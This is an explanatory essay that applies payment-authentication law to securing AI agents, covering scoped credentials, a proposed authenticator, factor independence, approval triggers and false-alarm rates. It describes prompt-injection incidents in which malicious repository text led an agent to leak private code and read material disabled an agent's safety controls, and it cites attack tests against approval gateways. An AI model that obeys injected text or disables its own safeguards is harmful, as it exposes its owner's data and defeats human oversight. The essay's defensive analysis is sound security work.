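In some ways, agents are better suited to strict security than people are. Customers may abandon a purchase if a check takes too long, but an agent can sign every request, log in again every few minutes and wait an hour for permission. South describes an existing standard that lets an agent send an approval request to its owner's device and continue other work until the answer arrives. Checks that a person must answer are still inconvenient, so the strictest checks should be ones that software can complete alone.

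An agent can also work with much narrower credentials. A customer's login typically opens the whole account, but an agent's credential can be valid for one service, one kind of action and the length of one task. The agent doesn't even need to hold the credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that keep it and make the call themselves, so an attacker who controls the agent can't steal it. Deciding what to allow is difficult, and Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what its task will require. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to grant every permission.

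Record-keeping can also be better for an agent, because it acts only through software and its operator can log every tool call. South recommends credentials that name both the agent and the person who authorized it, so that the log identifies both. The operator should keep the log where the agent cannot access it, since an attacker who has taken over the agent could otherwise alter the evidence. The operator can also suspend a suspicious agent at once, because doing so only delays some work, whereas a bank that blocks a customer's card may leave someone unable to buy food.

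### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, combines many of these advantages. Ganesan designed it in response to five security incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials. In one, malicious text in a public code repository led an agent to publish material from private repositories, which it could reach because its token gave it access to everything its user could open. In others, malware collected keys from developers' machines, or material that an agent read disabled safety controls inside the agent. Ganesan concludes that the credentials were too easy to copy and too broad, that the safeguards were in the wrong place, and that services could not tell an agent's actions from its owner's.

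The design treats the agent as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and uses a different key for each service. An ordinary program called the runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections.

The owner first signs a mandate that lists the services and actions the agent is permitted to use, specifies which actions need fresh approval, and sets an expiry date. The authenticator shows a plain-language version, and the owner signs with an ordinary passkey. If the agent may delegate, the mandate it passes on can't allow more services or actions than its own or last longer.

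Suppose the agent that manages a company's cloud systems is about to delete the production database, and the mandate lists deletion as an action that needs fresh approval:

1. The agent requests the deletion, and the cloud provider issues a one-time challenge.
2. The runtime identifies the provider from the live network connection and supplies its address to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate is still valid and permits this action at this service.
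4. It sends a summary of that exact action to the owner's phone, and the owner signs the approval with a passkey.
5. The authenticator signs the request with the agent's key and attaches the owner's approval.
6. The provider verifies both signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

For routine actions, the authenticator skips the fourth step and relies on the mandate alone. A marker in each signed request shows the provider whether the action falls within the mandate or a human has specifically approved it.

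The second step uses a feature of passkeys. When a person uses a passkey, the browser supplies the website's address, so even a convincing imitation of the bank's site gets nothing that can be used at the real bank. NIST calls this phishing resistance and stresses that it doesn't depend on the person's vigilance. An attacker may convince a language model that a fake site belongs to the bank, but under Ganesan's design the model can't choose which address goes into the signature, and the agent has no key for the fake site. This protection requires that the agent be unable to rewrite the runtime, because otherwise it could also choose the address.

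Services need some way to judge how well an agent's keys are protected without studying every manufacturer's hardware. Ganesan defines four assurance levels for this purpose:

- **AL0:** The key is in ordinary software.
- **AL1:** The key is in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity from its cloud provider.
- **AL2:** The key is in dedicated secure hardware, but the other software on the machine is not isolated. This is typical of what a laptop could achieve.
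- **AL3:** The key and the agent's code are both in a trusted execution environment, with attestation of the runtime.

A software registry could then require AL2 and human approval before an agent publishes anything. The levels measure resistance to theft and tampering but indicate little about resistance to prompt injection, so an AL3 agent keeps its level even after it reads a malicious email.

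The authenticator also records every request it signs or refuses. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who removes an entry breaks the chain. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but that would leave a detectable gap.

Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but this is one researcher's judgement about a proposal. There is no full implementation, no measurement of its speed, usability or security, and no formal proof that the protocol works. The analysis excludes attackers with administrator access to a developer's machine. On a laptop, the authenticator relies on software checks to identify which program is requesting a signature, and Ganesan acknowledges that such an attacker could defeat them.

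The forged invoice could still lead to a fraudulent payment even if everything worked as intended. The bank is a service the agent may use, and paying suppliers is part of its job. If the mandate allows payments of up to 5,000 euros without fresh approval, the authenticator will sign the transfer to the fraudster. If the mandate requires approval, the owner will receive an accurate summary containing the fraudster's account number and will have to notice that the number is wrong. A stricter mandate could limit payments to accounts the company has paid before. That would stop this fraud, but the owner would have to give approval whenever a supplier is new or changes banks.

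## Are two checks on one device independent?

Two checks on one device are only partly independent, because whoever takes over the device may be able to pass both. They can still be much safer than one check, depending mostly on how likely a single event, such as a malware infection, is to defeat both.

### The rule on multi-purpose devices

European law lets a customer order a payment and authenticate it on the same phone, but it attaches conditions. They are in Article 9 of the Commission's regulation, in the chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. A breach of one factor must not make the other factors less reliable. A stricter duty applies to a multi-purpose device, meaning a phone, tablet or computer that the customer uses both to order a payment and to authenticate it. The payment provider must reduce the risk that would follow if someone compromised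 the device, and its measures must include:

- separate secure execution environments, which isolate sensitive software from everything else on the device
- ways to ensure that neither the customer nor anyone else has altered the device or its software
- ways to limit the damage if someone has altered them

Britain's version, the FCA's *Independence of the elements*, has the same wording.

Article 4 also protects independence by forbidding the bank to reveal which factor was wrong when authentication fails. A thief who has to guess both a four-digit PIN and a six-digit code faces 10 billion combinations. If the bank revealed which one was wrong, the thief could guess them one at a time and would need at most about a million attempts. The same article requires the bank to block further attempts after no more than five failures in a row.

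Article 9 is much vaguer. It doesn't specify how well the execution environments must be separated, or whether the separation has to rely on hardware.

### How the rule became looser

*On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* (Haupert and Müller, 2018) describes how the EBA relaxed the rule while drafting it. The EBA's discussion paper suggested that customers should order and confirm a payment through independent or segregated channels. It also mentioned "discrete trusted execution environments", which Haupert and Müller took to mean that a phone would need special hardware. The final draft of February 2017 dropped the separate channels and asked only for "separated secure execution environments". The EBA also made clear that customers could use one phone for both steps.

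One respondent to the discussion paper, whose comments appear in the EBA's *Response to discussion on RTS on strong customer authentication and secure communication*, considered the common practice of sending a code to the customer's phone. This makes sense for a purchase on a computer, because a thief at the computer is unlikely to have the phone as well. The respondent called it "clearly flawed" for a purchase on the phone itself, since a thief who controls the phone also receives the code. But the respondent accepted a phone combined with a password or a fingerprint, as long as the phone held its secret in secure hardware, because malware could copy it from anywhere else. The respondent thought Apple Pay and Android Pay came closest to meeting the requirements.

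Another respondent to the EBA warned that requiring separate channels would limit mobile banking, since customers might have only their phone with them, and proposed separating the factors in software instead. The EMA, a trade association for electronic-money firms, acknowledged in its response that an attacker who compromised a phone might get several factors at once, and that secure hardware could reduce this risk. It still asked for a flexible, risk-based approach.

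Both sides were partly right. Many people want to bank using only a phone, and a rule that ignored this would have been hard to enforce. But separation in software depends on the operating system that maintains it, so it offers the least protection against the most serious malware, which compromises the operating system itself.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, still found the rule too vague after it took effect in March 2018. The BSI's *Strong customer authentication* points out that the regulation never specifies how strongly a device must resist an attacker. The agency proposed the level "substantial", a term from EU rules on electronic identity. Dedicated code generators can reach that level, as can phones that keep the secrets in protected hardware. The BSI would accept phones without such hardware only for a transitional period and with strict risk management. It also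 wanted a clearer definition of independence, perhaps as a list of obvious violations.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

Suppose that, over some period, an attacker gets past one factor with probability *a* and past the other with probability *b*, for unrelated reasons. If nothing else can go wrong, both fail with probability *ab*. Now add a common cause, such as malware that controls the whole phone, which occurs with probability *c* and defeats both factors. There are two ways for both to fail. The common cause may occur, or it may not occur (probability 1 − *c*) and the factors fail separately. The total is:

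P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*

If each factor has a 1/1,000 chance of failing separately (*a* and *b*) and the two are independent, they fail together once in a million. If there is also a 1/5,000 chance of a common cause that defeats both (*c*), they fail together about 201 times in a million. The risk is about 200 times as high, even though the common cause is only one-fifth as likely as either factor's separate failure.

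| Chance of a common cause | Chance that both factors fail | Compared with independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 time |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in a million | 2 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 1 in 5,000 | 201 in a million | 201 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,001 in a million | 1,001 times |

These probabilities are made up, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones. But the formula still shows where effort helps most. With *c* at 1/5,000, making one factor ten times harder to break only lowers the result from 201 to 200.1 in a million, while halving *c* lowers it to 101.

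The second factor is still useful. With only one factor, the attacker would succeed about 1,200 times in a million, either through that factor's own weakness or through the common cause. Adding the other factor makes success six times less likely, which is well worth the small inconvenience, but a bank that assumed the factors were independent would have expected success to be about a thousand times less likely.

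In practice, *c* isn't constant. As more customers bank on a single phone, attackers gain more from malware that takes over phones, so a bank that estimates *c* from past losses may underestimate it. Payer manipulation is also a common-cause failure, because a deceived customer supplies both factors, and better hardware doesn't prevent this.

### One phone with two apps

German banks are a good case study because they separated ordering a payment from confirming it before they allowed customers to combine the two steps. German customers typically confirm a transfer with a one-time code called a transaction authentication number (TAN). In one established method, chipTAN, the customer puts their bank card into a small dedicated reader, which generates the code. According to Haupert and Müller, the rule in German online banking was never to order and confirm a payment on the same device, until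 the banks introduced apps that did both on one phone.

The researchers' first study, *AppTAN (In)Security*, examined an app from the German savings banks. Their university, FAU, announced the results in *An easy target for hackers* (2015) and argued that better programming could not solve the problem. Malware with system rights has more power over the phone than the banking app does, so it can always get around the app's defences. The savings banks replied that the attack worked only under laboratory conditions, because the researchers had prepared the phone in advance.

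The 2018 study met part of this objection by starting with an unmodified Android phone, though it still assumed that the phone had a known weakness that let malware take full control. Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and Norisbank all let customers run the banking app and the TAN app on one phone. At all three, the researchers could change a payment without the customer noticing. Both apps still showed the payment the customer had entered, while the bank received a different one with a valid TAN. The customer could have discovered the fraud only by checking the account from another device. The attack did not work against a fourth bank, Comdirect, because the bank required two devices.

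Dynamic linking didn't help here. As the rule requires, the TAN was valid only for the amount and payee the bank had received, but the phone displayed different details. Linking the code to the payment protects customers only if they can also trust what the phone displays.

OneSpan, whose technology these TAN apps use, replied to the researchers in *Mitigating Transaction Manipulation Attacks against App-based Authentication Schemes*. OneSpan denies that its product had a vulnerability but, like the researchers, identifies the root cause as running the whole scheme on one open, multi-purpose device.

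The danger to customers is hard to estimate. When Haupert and Müller published their work, they knew of no public reports of losses. This is weak evidence of safety, because in 2016 only 13% of German online banking users ordered and confirmed payments on the same device. On the other hand, the attack required complete control of the phone, which attackers do not have over most phones. The apps have also changed since then, so the study doesn't show how secure any particular bank is today. But its general argument doesn't depend on the version of the app. An ordinary app cannot reliably inspect the operating system it runs on, because a compromised system can return false information.

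### What makes a common failure less likely

Separate apps, secure hardware and dedicated devices all reduce *c*, but they protect against different causes:

| Measure | What it helps against | What can still defeat both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate apps on one phone | A flaw in one of the apps | Malware that controls the operating system |
| Keys in secure hardware | Copying the keys to another device | Malware that shows false details and has the real key approve the payment |
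| A second phone or computer | Malware on one device | Infection of both devices, or a link between them |
| A dedicated reader with its own screen | Malware on the phone and the computer | A customer who is deceived or doesn't check the screen |

**Separate apps** help because modern phones run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data. If a bank combines ordering and approval in one app, a flaw in that app exposes both. Haupert and Müller point out that this can weaken security even for customers who order payments on a computer. They may have to log in to the full banking app to approve a payment, which gives malware on the phone access to both steps.

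**Secure hardware** helps prevent attackers from copying keys. Haupert and Müller copied activated TAN apps from all four banks to another phone, and the copies produced the same codes. The apps identified their phone by values that an attacker could easily fake. Article 7 of the regulation requires measures against such copying, and keeping the key inside a security chip would be one. But the chip has no access to the screen and normally signs whatever the phone's software sends it. Protecting the customer from a false display requires hardware that also isolates the screen and buttons, as the respondent who favoured secure hardware told the EBA.

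**Dedicated readers** are safer still because customers cannot install apps on them, which leaves malware few ways in. Haupert and Müller write that people who use one can "sleep soundly", as long as they check the details on its screen. But a reader is one more thing to carry, and banks, which used to supply them free, later made customers buy them.

### When two devices behave like one

Two devices are not automatically independent. *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (Konoth, van der Veen and Bos, 2017) examines the synchronisation of phones and computers, which phone makers and app stores provide so that people can use their messages and apps on all their devices. If a bank's text message also appears on the computer, malware there can read the code without access to the phone. Control of the computer can also help an attacker reach the phone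 in some cases. SecurityWeek's *Two-Factor Authentication Bypassed in Simple Attacks* reports that the researchers demonstrated attacks on both Android and Apple phones.

VUSec, the researchers' group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, reports that it found the weakness in 2014, alerted Google and demonstrated it to banks in February 2015. Suppliers have had more than a decade to change the specific features involved. The underlying conflict remains, because synchronisation saves customers from having to pick up the other device, which is both why they like it and why it is dangerous.

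Attackers can also use one device to reach another through their owner. Schneier's *Bypassing Two-Factor Authentication* describes Eurograbber, a banking fraud that began with an infected computer. When the customer visited their bank's site, the malware displayed a request for their phone number, supposedly for a security upgrade. The fraudsters could then use the number to attack the second factor. The two devices were separate, but the customer trusted a message on the infected computer about what to do with the phone.

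### Text-message codes and synced passkeys

In American guidance, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also treats two channels that end on one device as separate, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the person's participation. A phone can meet this condition unless malware controls it. A computer that automatically receives the phone's text messages doesn't meet it. Email doesn't count as a separate channel.

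Codes sent by text message or phone call are the only type of authenticator that NIST currently classifies as restricted. Organisations may use them only if they offer an unrestricted alternative, warn people about the risks, include those risks in their own assessment and plan for when such codes are no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, they should check for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or a transfer of the number to another phone company, because whoever controls the number receives the code, even if the customer still has the phone. NIST still allows these codes because some public services need them.

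A passkey deliberately combines two factors in one device: the key itself and the PIN, fingerprint or face check that unlocks it. NIST accepts this as multi-factor authentication. Unlocking the passkey must be a separate step from unlocking the phone, so a person who snatches an unlocked phone can't immediately use the passkey. But NIST allows the same PIN for both steps. This creates another common cause of failure, because a thief who sees the owner type the PIN and then steals the phone has both factors.

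Many passkeys now also synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud service. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* explains that synced passkeys can meet the middle of NIST's three levels of authentication strength but not the highest, which requires a key that cannot leave its hardware. Someone else might get a synced key by breaking into the cloud service, by abusing the recovery process to take over the owner's account, or because the owner shared it. Providers can reduce these risks by encrypting the keys with a secret that only the owner has and by requiring strong authentication before adding a new device.

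Synced passkeys are still considerably better than text-message codes for most people, because a fake website cannot collect and reuse them. NIST warns that strict demands for proof of a passkey's origin could drive the public back to weaker methods. A service can tell whether a passkey can sync, so it could accept a synced one for ordinary logins but require one that stays on a single device before somebody deletes a production database.

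### Two biometric factors

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would loosen the requirement that the two factors be of different kinds. According to Sartor and Orban's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), a bank could combine two biometric factors, such as a face scan and typing rhythm, if it can prove they are independent. Guidelines on how to do this are due 18 months after the regulation enters into force, three months before most of its rules apply.

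Independence could mean that the two checks' errors are unrelated, or that a single attack can't defeat both. A face check and a typing check may be independent in the first sense, because a stranger who looks like the customer probably doesn't also type like them. Banks can test this by measuring how often impostors pass each check and how often they pass both. But the same phone usually records the face and the typing, so malware that can feed false data to the bank's app may be able to fake both. Tests on uncompromised phones will not reveal this. The guidelines will be of limited use if they require only evidence that the errors are unrelated.

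Typing rhythm is a surprising choice for a full authentication factor. In the earlier consultation, the EMA argued that behaviour couldn't be attributed uniquely to one customer and was better suited to assessing risk. NIST's requirement is stricter than the planned EU rule because it accepts a biometric check only together with a physical authenticator.

Sartor and Orban also report that banks would have to offer at least one free method of strong authentication that doesn't need a mobile phone, unless the customer has signed a digital-only contract. The requirement is meant for accessibility, but it could also keep dedicated readers available to customers who want them for security.

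### Three ways to approve an agent's action

For an agent, independence depends on whether the event that causes a harmful request can also produce the approval. In the small company example, the agent requests approval to pay a 4,800-euro invoice.

If the agent runs on the same laptop that displays the approval, whether the approval is an independent check depends on what the agent can do there. An agent that can only call a few tools, through a program it can't change, may be unable to affect the approval window. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard may be able to press the button itself, and one that can install software may be able to change what the owner sees. Tamper detection of the kind Article 9 requires may miss this, because the owner installed the agent and gave it these permissions, so nobody has secretly altered the laptop.

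The situation is worse if the agent reads its owner's mail and messages and the bank sends a code by one of those routes. Konoth and colleagues had to assume malware on the computer. Here, the owner has deliberately connected the two channels, and an attacker only needs to mislead the agent. In the formula, *c* becomes almost as large as the probability that someone takes over the agent, so the code adds hardly any protection. This setup also breaks NIST's condition for a separate channel, because information passes between the channels without the owner doing anything. Blocking the agent from the bank's messages would help, but an approval that doesn't involve a readable code is safer.

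The two checks share the fewest causes of failure when the agent runs in the cloud and the owner approves its actions on a phone. An attacker who takes over the agent then has no direct route to the phone, although the owner can easily create one, for example by installing an assistant on the phone that the same cloud account controls. A synced passkey may also be available on other machines, including one the agent uses, although somebody would still have to unlock it there. The agent should also be unable to change the phone number used for approvals or add a new approval device. NIST treats changing the registered number as adding a new authenticator, which has its own security requirements.

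Separate devices also reduce risk by a smaller proportion if the approver tends to miss bad requests, as the owner might miss the forged invoice. Suppose the agent makes a harmful request with probability 1/1,000, and its owner wrongly approves one in ten of them. With no common cause, 100 harmful actions would get through per million requests. A common cause with probability 1/5,000 would raise this to 300, three times as many rather than 200 times. At these rates, removing the common cause would prevent two-thirds of the harm, and a perfectly attentive owner would prevent one-third.

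### An experiment in which the phone made no difference

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested how much a second device adds to the approval of an agent's actions. In both versions of their system, a gateway on a separate machine, which the agent couldn't control, held each action until someone approved it. One version showed the approval card on the owner's phone, and the owner signed with a passkey. The other showed the same card on the machine where the agent ran and asked for confirmation without a signature.

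The researchers ran 28 attack scenarios against five kinds of simulated approver, which ranged from comparing every detail to often approving without reading. The two versions had the same attack success rate in 137 of these 140 combinations. The researchers also used 609 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and the two versions performed identically in every comparison.

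All three differences arose in attacks where the agent tried to reuse an earlier approval for a different recipient. They were caused by an "allow similar" option, not by the use of a phone. Only the phone version had this option, which let the owner approve later actions in advance within fixed limits. It cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read only the main details, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless tick also approved the later actions.

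Kodathala and colleagues report this as a negative result and explain why it was inevitable. Their attacker controlled the agent but never the host's display, so a card on the laptop was as trustworthy as the same card on a phone. In the formula above, this assumption set the main component of *c* to zero, so using a phone to reduce *c* further made no difference.

The experiment therefore can't show how often attackers compromise a host, or how much a phone helps when they do. Each combination ran at most 20 times, so a host failure with a probability of 1 in 5,000 might well never have occurred, even if the researchers had included one. The experiment also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people read a card more carefully on a separate device.

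The result is still useful to developers because it suggests that much of the benefit people attribute to the phone comes from the trustworthy card, which a laptop can also display if the agent cannot interfere with it. A company that sends approvals to a phone but lets the agent write the text has only the less important of the two protections.

### When a second device matters

Kodathala and colleagues consider a second device worthwhile when the agent's host may be vulnerable to compromise or when somebody may later need proof of the approval.

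The danger to the host depends largely on the agent's permissions. A coding agent that runs commands and installs other people's software gives an attacker many ways to take over the machine, including its screen. An agent that works in a virtual machine, with no access to the owner's desktop, gives far fewer. In that case a confirmation on the desktop may be adequate for moderate payments, and it is quicker than finding a phone. But the isolation must always hold, and the owner may break it by granting a new permission to get a task done.

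The value of proof depends on who might dispute the approval. If the company's bank or insurer asks whether the owner approved a payment, a log entry on the agent's machine is poor evidence, since whoever controlled the machine could have written it. A signature from a key on the owner's phone is much stronger evidence because it shows that the key signed that particular action, but it doesn't show that the phone displayed the action correctly or that the owner read it. A security key plugged into the laptop could also produce a signature, but the owner would still depend on the laptop's screen to know what they were signing.

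The case for a separate device is strong when the action is deleting a production database. The loss could be permanent, the agent probably has extensive access to the company's machines, and an administrator can spare a minute a few times a year. Even a dedicated device with its own screen might be reasonable. Bank customers disliked paying for readers and carrying them, but a company could keep one in a drawer.

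## When should an action trigger an extra check?

An administrator can spare a minute to approve the deletion of a production database, but not to approve each of the hundreds of tool calls an agent makes in a long task, so there has to be a way to select the few calls that need approval. Payment providers select transactions for extra checks mainly by scoring risk, which works because they handle enormous numbers of similar transactions and soon find out about many of their mistakes. The owner of an agent usually has neither advantage and will mostly do better with fixed rules.

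### How payment providers score risk

The main risk-based exemption in the European Commission's regulation is called transaction risk analysis. It lets a provider skip SCA for a remote payment if a real-time analysis finds none of these warning signs:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer
- unusual information about the payer's device or software
- malware during the authentication
- a known fraud scenario
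- an abnormal location for the payer
- a high-risk location for the payee

The provider has to turn the evidence into a risk score for each payment, using the spending histories of the customer and its other customers. A 200-euro order for running shoes may look ordinary for someone who buys sports gear every month but odd for someone who has only ever bought train tickets. The planned Payment Services Regulation would list the data that a payer's provider may use. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) includes the range of internet addresses the customer connects from, device identifiers and information from other providers that suspect fraud.

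A low risk score isn't enough for the exemption. The payment must also be below a ceiling, and the provider's own fraud rate must be no higher than the reference rate for that ceiling. The annex to the regulation sets these rates:

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Reference fraud rate for remote card payments | Reference fraud rate for remote bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
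| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can therefore use this exemption for card payments of up to 250 euros. To exempt card payments of up to 500 euros instead of 100, a provider needs a fraud rate 13 times lower. At the reference rate for each limit, the expected fraud is 13 cents on a 100-euro card payment, 15 cents on a 250-euro payment and 5 cents on a 500-euro payment.

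The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments of one type by the value of all its remote payments of that type over 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money. Payments that went through SCA also count, so the overall rate can be low even when the rate among exempt payments is high. Suppose a provider exempts 10% of its card payments by value, and 0.3% of that value is fraudulent, while the rate for the other 90% is 0.02%. Its overall rate is 0.048%, low enough for the 250-euro ceiling, although the rate among exempt payments is five times the reference rate. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator who asks for the data can see the difference.

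If the provider's rate goes above the reference rate, it must immediately tell the authorities and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, the provider loses the exemption in that range until its rate has been at or below the reference rate for one quarter. Auditors check the method and the figures at least once a year.

These rates may change, because the planned regulation would require the EBA to draft new conditions for low-risk payments within a year of its entry into force.

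### Small payments and running counters

A separate exemption covers remote payments of up to 30 euros each. The provider must also apply one of two running limits, either a total of 100 euros or five payments since the customer last went through SCA. If the provider counts the total, someone who spends 30 euros at a time with a stolen card number would face a check by the fifth purchase, because the first four come to 120 euros. The running limit restricts the loss without anyone having to judge which purchases look suspicious.

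Contactless payments in shops have a similar rule, with a limit of 50 euros per payment and a running limit of 150 euros or five payments. Until March 2026, Britain's limits were £100 per payment and a running limit of £300 or five payments. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) replaced these limits with the provider's own judgement that a payment is low-risk. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), providers may add other risk indicators to the required ones. Most banks are likely to keep their existing limits for now, according to the trade association UK Finance, so most customers will not notice a change.

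British banks can consider replacing counters with judgement because they have years of data on contactless fraud. A new agent has no such record, so counters are the better place to start.

### What agents lack

Risk scoring works for payments when there are vast numbers of similar transactions, each one has a price, and customers report many of the mistakes. Statements help customers notice unfamiliar payments, often within weeks, though victims of an investment scam may take much longer. Card fraud is also common enough to give providers plenty of examples to learn from.

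Card payments are easier to compare with one another than an AI agent's actions are. Every card payment has an amount, a payee, a time and usually a location, whereas in one hour an agent might correct a spreadsheet, answer a customer and change who can open a folder. A good record on spreadsheets is little reason to expect the agent to choose the right folder permissions. Its normal behaviour also changes when its owner gives it a new kind of task, so an unusual action is weaker evidence of trouble than an unusual card payment.

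Even when the actions are similar, a single company may have too few of them to measure rare harm. If it sees no harm in *n* actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions are harmful, it would need about 30,000 actions in a row without harm. That takes a month at 1,000 actions a day but about four years at 20 a day. The developer will probably have replaced the model long before four years have passed.

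**A price.** A payment's amount puts a rough limit on the direct loss. Most other tool calls have no such number.

**Reports of mistakes.** Companies learn of some harmful actions quickly. If the small company pays a forged invoice, the real supplier will send a reminder, and if an agent deletes a live database, customers will complain within minutes. But nobody may ever discover that an agent sent a customer list to the wrong person. If a company finds only a quarter of the harmful actions, the true rate is four times the rate it measures.

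A vendor whose agents make purchases for millions of people could meet all three conditions fairly well. It could adopt something like the reference rates, letting its agents spend more without asking only if the measured rate of bad purchases stays low. It would need an easy way for customers to report mistakes and probably an outside auditor, since the vendor benefits from a low rate.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

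Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 consequential actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 of these actions is harmful. A detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones, and a person reviews every flagged action. These numbers are made up, but a detector this good would be useful in many settings.

There is one harmful action every ten days on average, or 0.1 a day, and the detector flags 0.09 of them a day. It also flags 2% of the roughly 1,000 harmless actions, which is 20 a day. The share of alarms that are true is:

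0.09 / (0.09 + 20) ≈ 1/223

The reviewer therefore sees about 20 false alarms a day and one true alarm every 11 days. The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time, assuming that the reviewer stops every harmful action they see:

| Arrangement | False alarms per day | True alarms | Average time between missed harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 1 in 223 | 100 days |
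| 50 actions a day instead of 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 223 | 2,000 days |
| Detector catches 99% instead of 90% | 20 | 1 in 203 | 1,000 days |
| Detector falsely flags 0.1% instead of 2% | 1 | 1 in 12 | 100 days |
| Fixed rule instead of the detector | 5 | 1 in 83 | 25 days |

Lower volume makes the reviewer's work manageable but doesn't change the share of alarms that are true. Catching more of the harmful actions prevents more damage, but the reviewer would hardly notice the difference. To make alarms worth taking seriously, the company has to flag fewer harmless actions, which is hard because its agents' ordinary work varies so much.

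The fixed rule in the last row holds five actions a day, such as payments to new accounts and deletions of live data, and catches 60% of the harmful actions. It raises few false alarms because harm is concentrated in a few kinds of action, but it misses harmful actions of any other kind. Whether it beats the detector depends on how much harm those other actions cause, which the company may not know.

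Harmful actions also tend to cluster, for example when many copies of an agent read the same malicious document. If 1 in 100 actions is harmful during an attack, almost a third of the alarms are correct. A sudden run of alarms is therefore a good reason to pause the agents.

The same calculation applies to banks, but their false alarms are spread over millions of customers. At a false-flag rate of 2%, someone who makes two card payments a day gets one unnecessary challenge every 25 days. The company's 20 false alarms may all go to one person on the same day, and people tend to stop reading prompts that are nearly always false alarms.

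### Lists and tiers of actions

Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The simplest trigger is a fixed list of action types that always need approval.

Payment law has such a list too. Under the planned EU regulation, customers would have to pass SCA to raise a spending limit or to change a password or contact details online. None of these actions moves money, but each can make later fraud easier. The equivalents for an agent are adding an approval device, granting itself a new tool and editing the rules that determine when it must ask for approval. Such changes should be rare, so checking every one should add little work.

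A longer list can be divided into tiers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests three as a baseline:

1. The agent can read data without approval.
2. Low-risk changes need approval from one reviewer.
3. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people or over a separate channel.

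The guidance also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day, how often the agent has made similar requests and any recent anomalies. If nobody answers in time, the default should be to block the action.

The second tier seems too strict for many agents. A coding agent may change hundreds of files in an afternoon, and asking about each one would lead reviewers to approve them automatically, which AWS itself warns against. The agent could instead work freely on a separate copy and ask once, before the changes go live, which would give the reviewer a more useful question.

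The first tier may be too lenient, because fetching a web page counts as reading but also sends a request to someone else's server. When Kodathala and colleagues replayed attacks from AgentDojo against their own design, 3% succeeded even with a simulated approver who compared every detail. All of these attacks used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone is often more useful than sorting them by type. The same deletion command can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on whether there is a recent backup that the agent can't access. Instead of asking for approval, the company can also make deletions take effect only after a week, which makes many irreversible deletions reversible and gives people time to notice a mistake.

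Whatever chooses the tier must also be outside the agent's influence. AWS warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because a malicious document could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. It recommends that ordinary rules make the decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input. Signals that the agent supplies have a similar problem. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that can require approval for actions the agent starts on its own initiative, but they don't count this trigger as a defence because the agent reports who started the action.

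Any list of actions that need a check will miss some. One gateway requires approval for any tool whose inputs nobody has defined in advance, and it refuses calls with an unknown argument. This follows the European payments default of checking unless an exemption applies. That default seems right for agents, though it will be tedious in the first few weeks. Outright refusal is also underused. If an agent never needs to delete backups, its policy can forbid it, so nobody has to answer a prompt about it.

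### First-time recipients

Paying someone new is riskier than paying a regular supplier. EU law lets banks skip strong customer authentication (SCA) for payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Customers must pass SCA to create or change the list, because otherwise a thief could add himself to it and then pay himself without SCA.

The gateway applies this idea to every recipient, account, web address and file path in a call. An email to the owner's accountant would trigger a check if it blind-copied a stranger. For payments, the rule should cover the account number as well as the supplier's name, since a forged invoice typically has the right name.

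Triggering a check when the recipient is new needs very little data. A company with 40 regular suppliers may add only one or two a month, so it would see few false alarms. But this trigger offers no protection if the agent sends the wrong amount to a familiar account, or a confidential file to a customer it writes to every day.

### Cumulative limits

An agent that can make payments of up to 100 euros without approval could still spend 5,000 euros in fifty payments. The gateway's default settings therefore require a new approval once a user's agents exceed five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data. The limit covers all of the user's sessions, so an attacker can't avoid it by opening more of them.

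The European counters reset only when the customer passes SCA, whereas the gateway's window moves forward with time. An agent that stayed just below the limit all day could spend about 28,800 dollars in 24 hours without triggering the limit, if no other rule applied. Five actions in ten minutes is also very few for a busy agent. A company could combine a short window, to catch sudden bursts, with a running total that resets only when the owner approves.

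Cumulative limits work best when each action does a small amount of damage. They don't help when a single call can delete everything.

### Standing permissions

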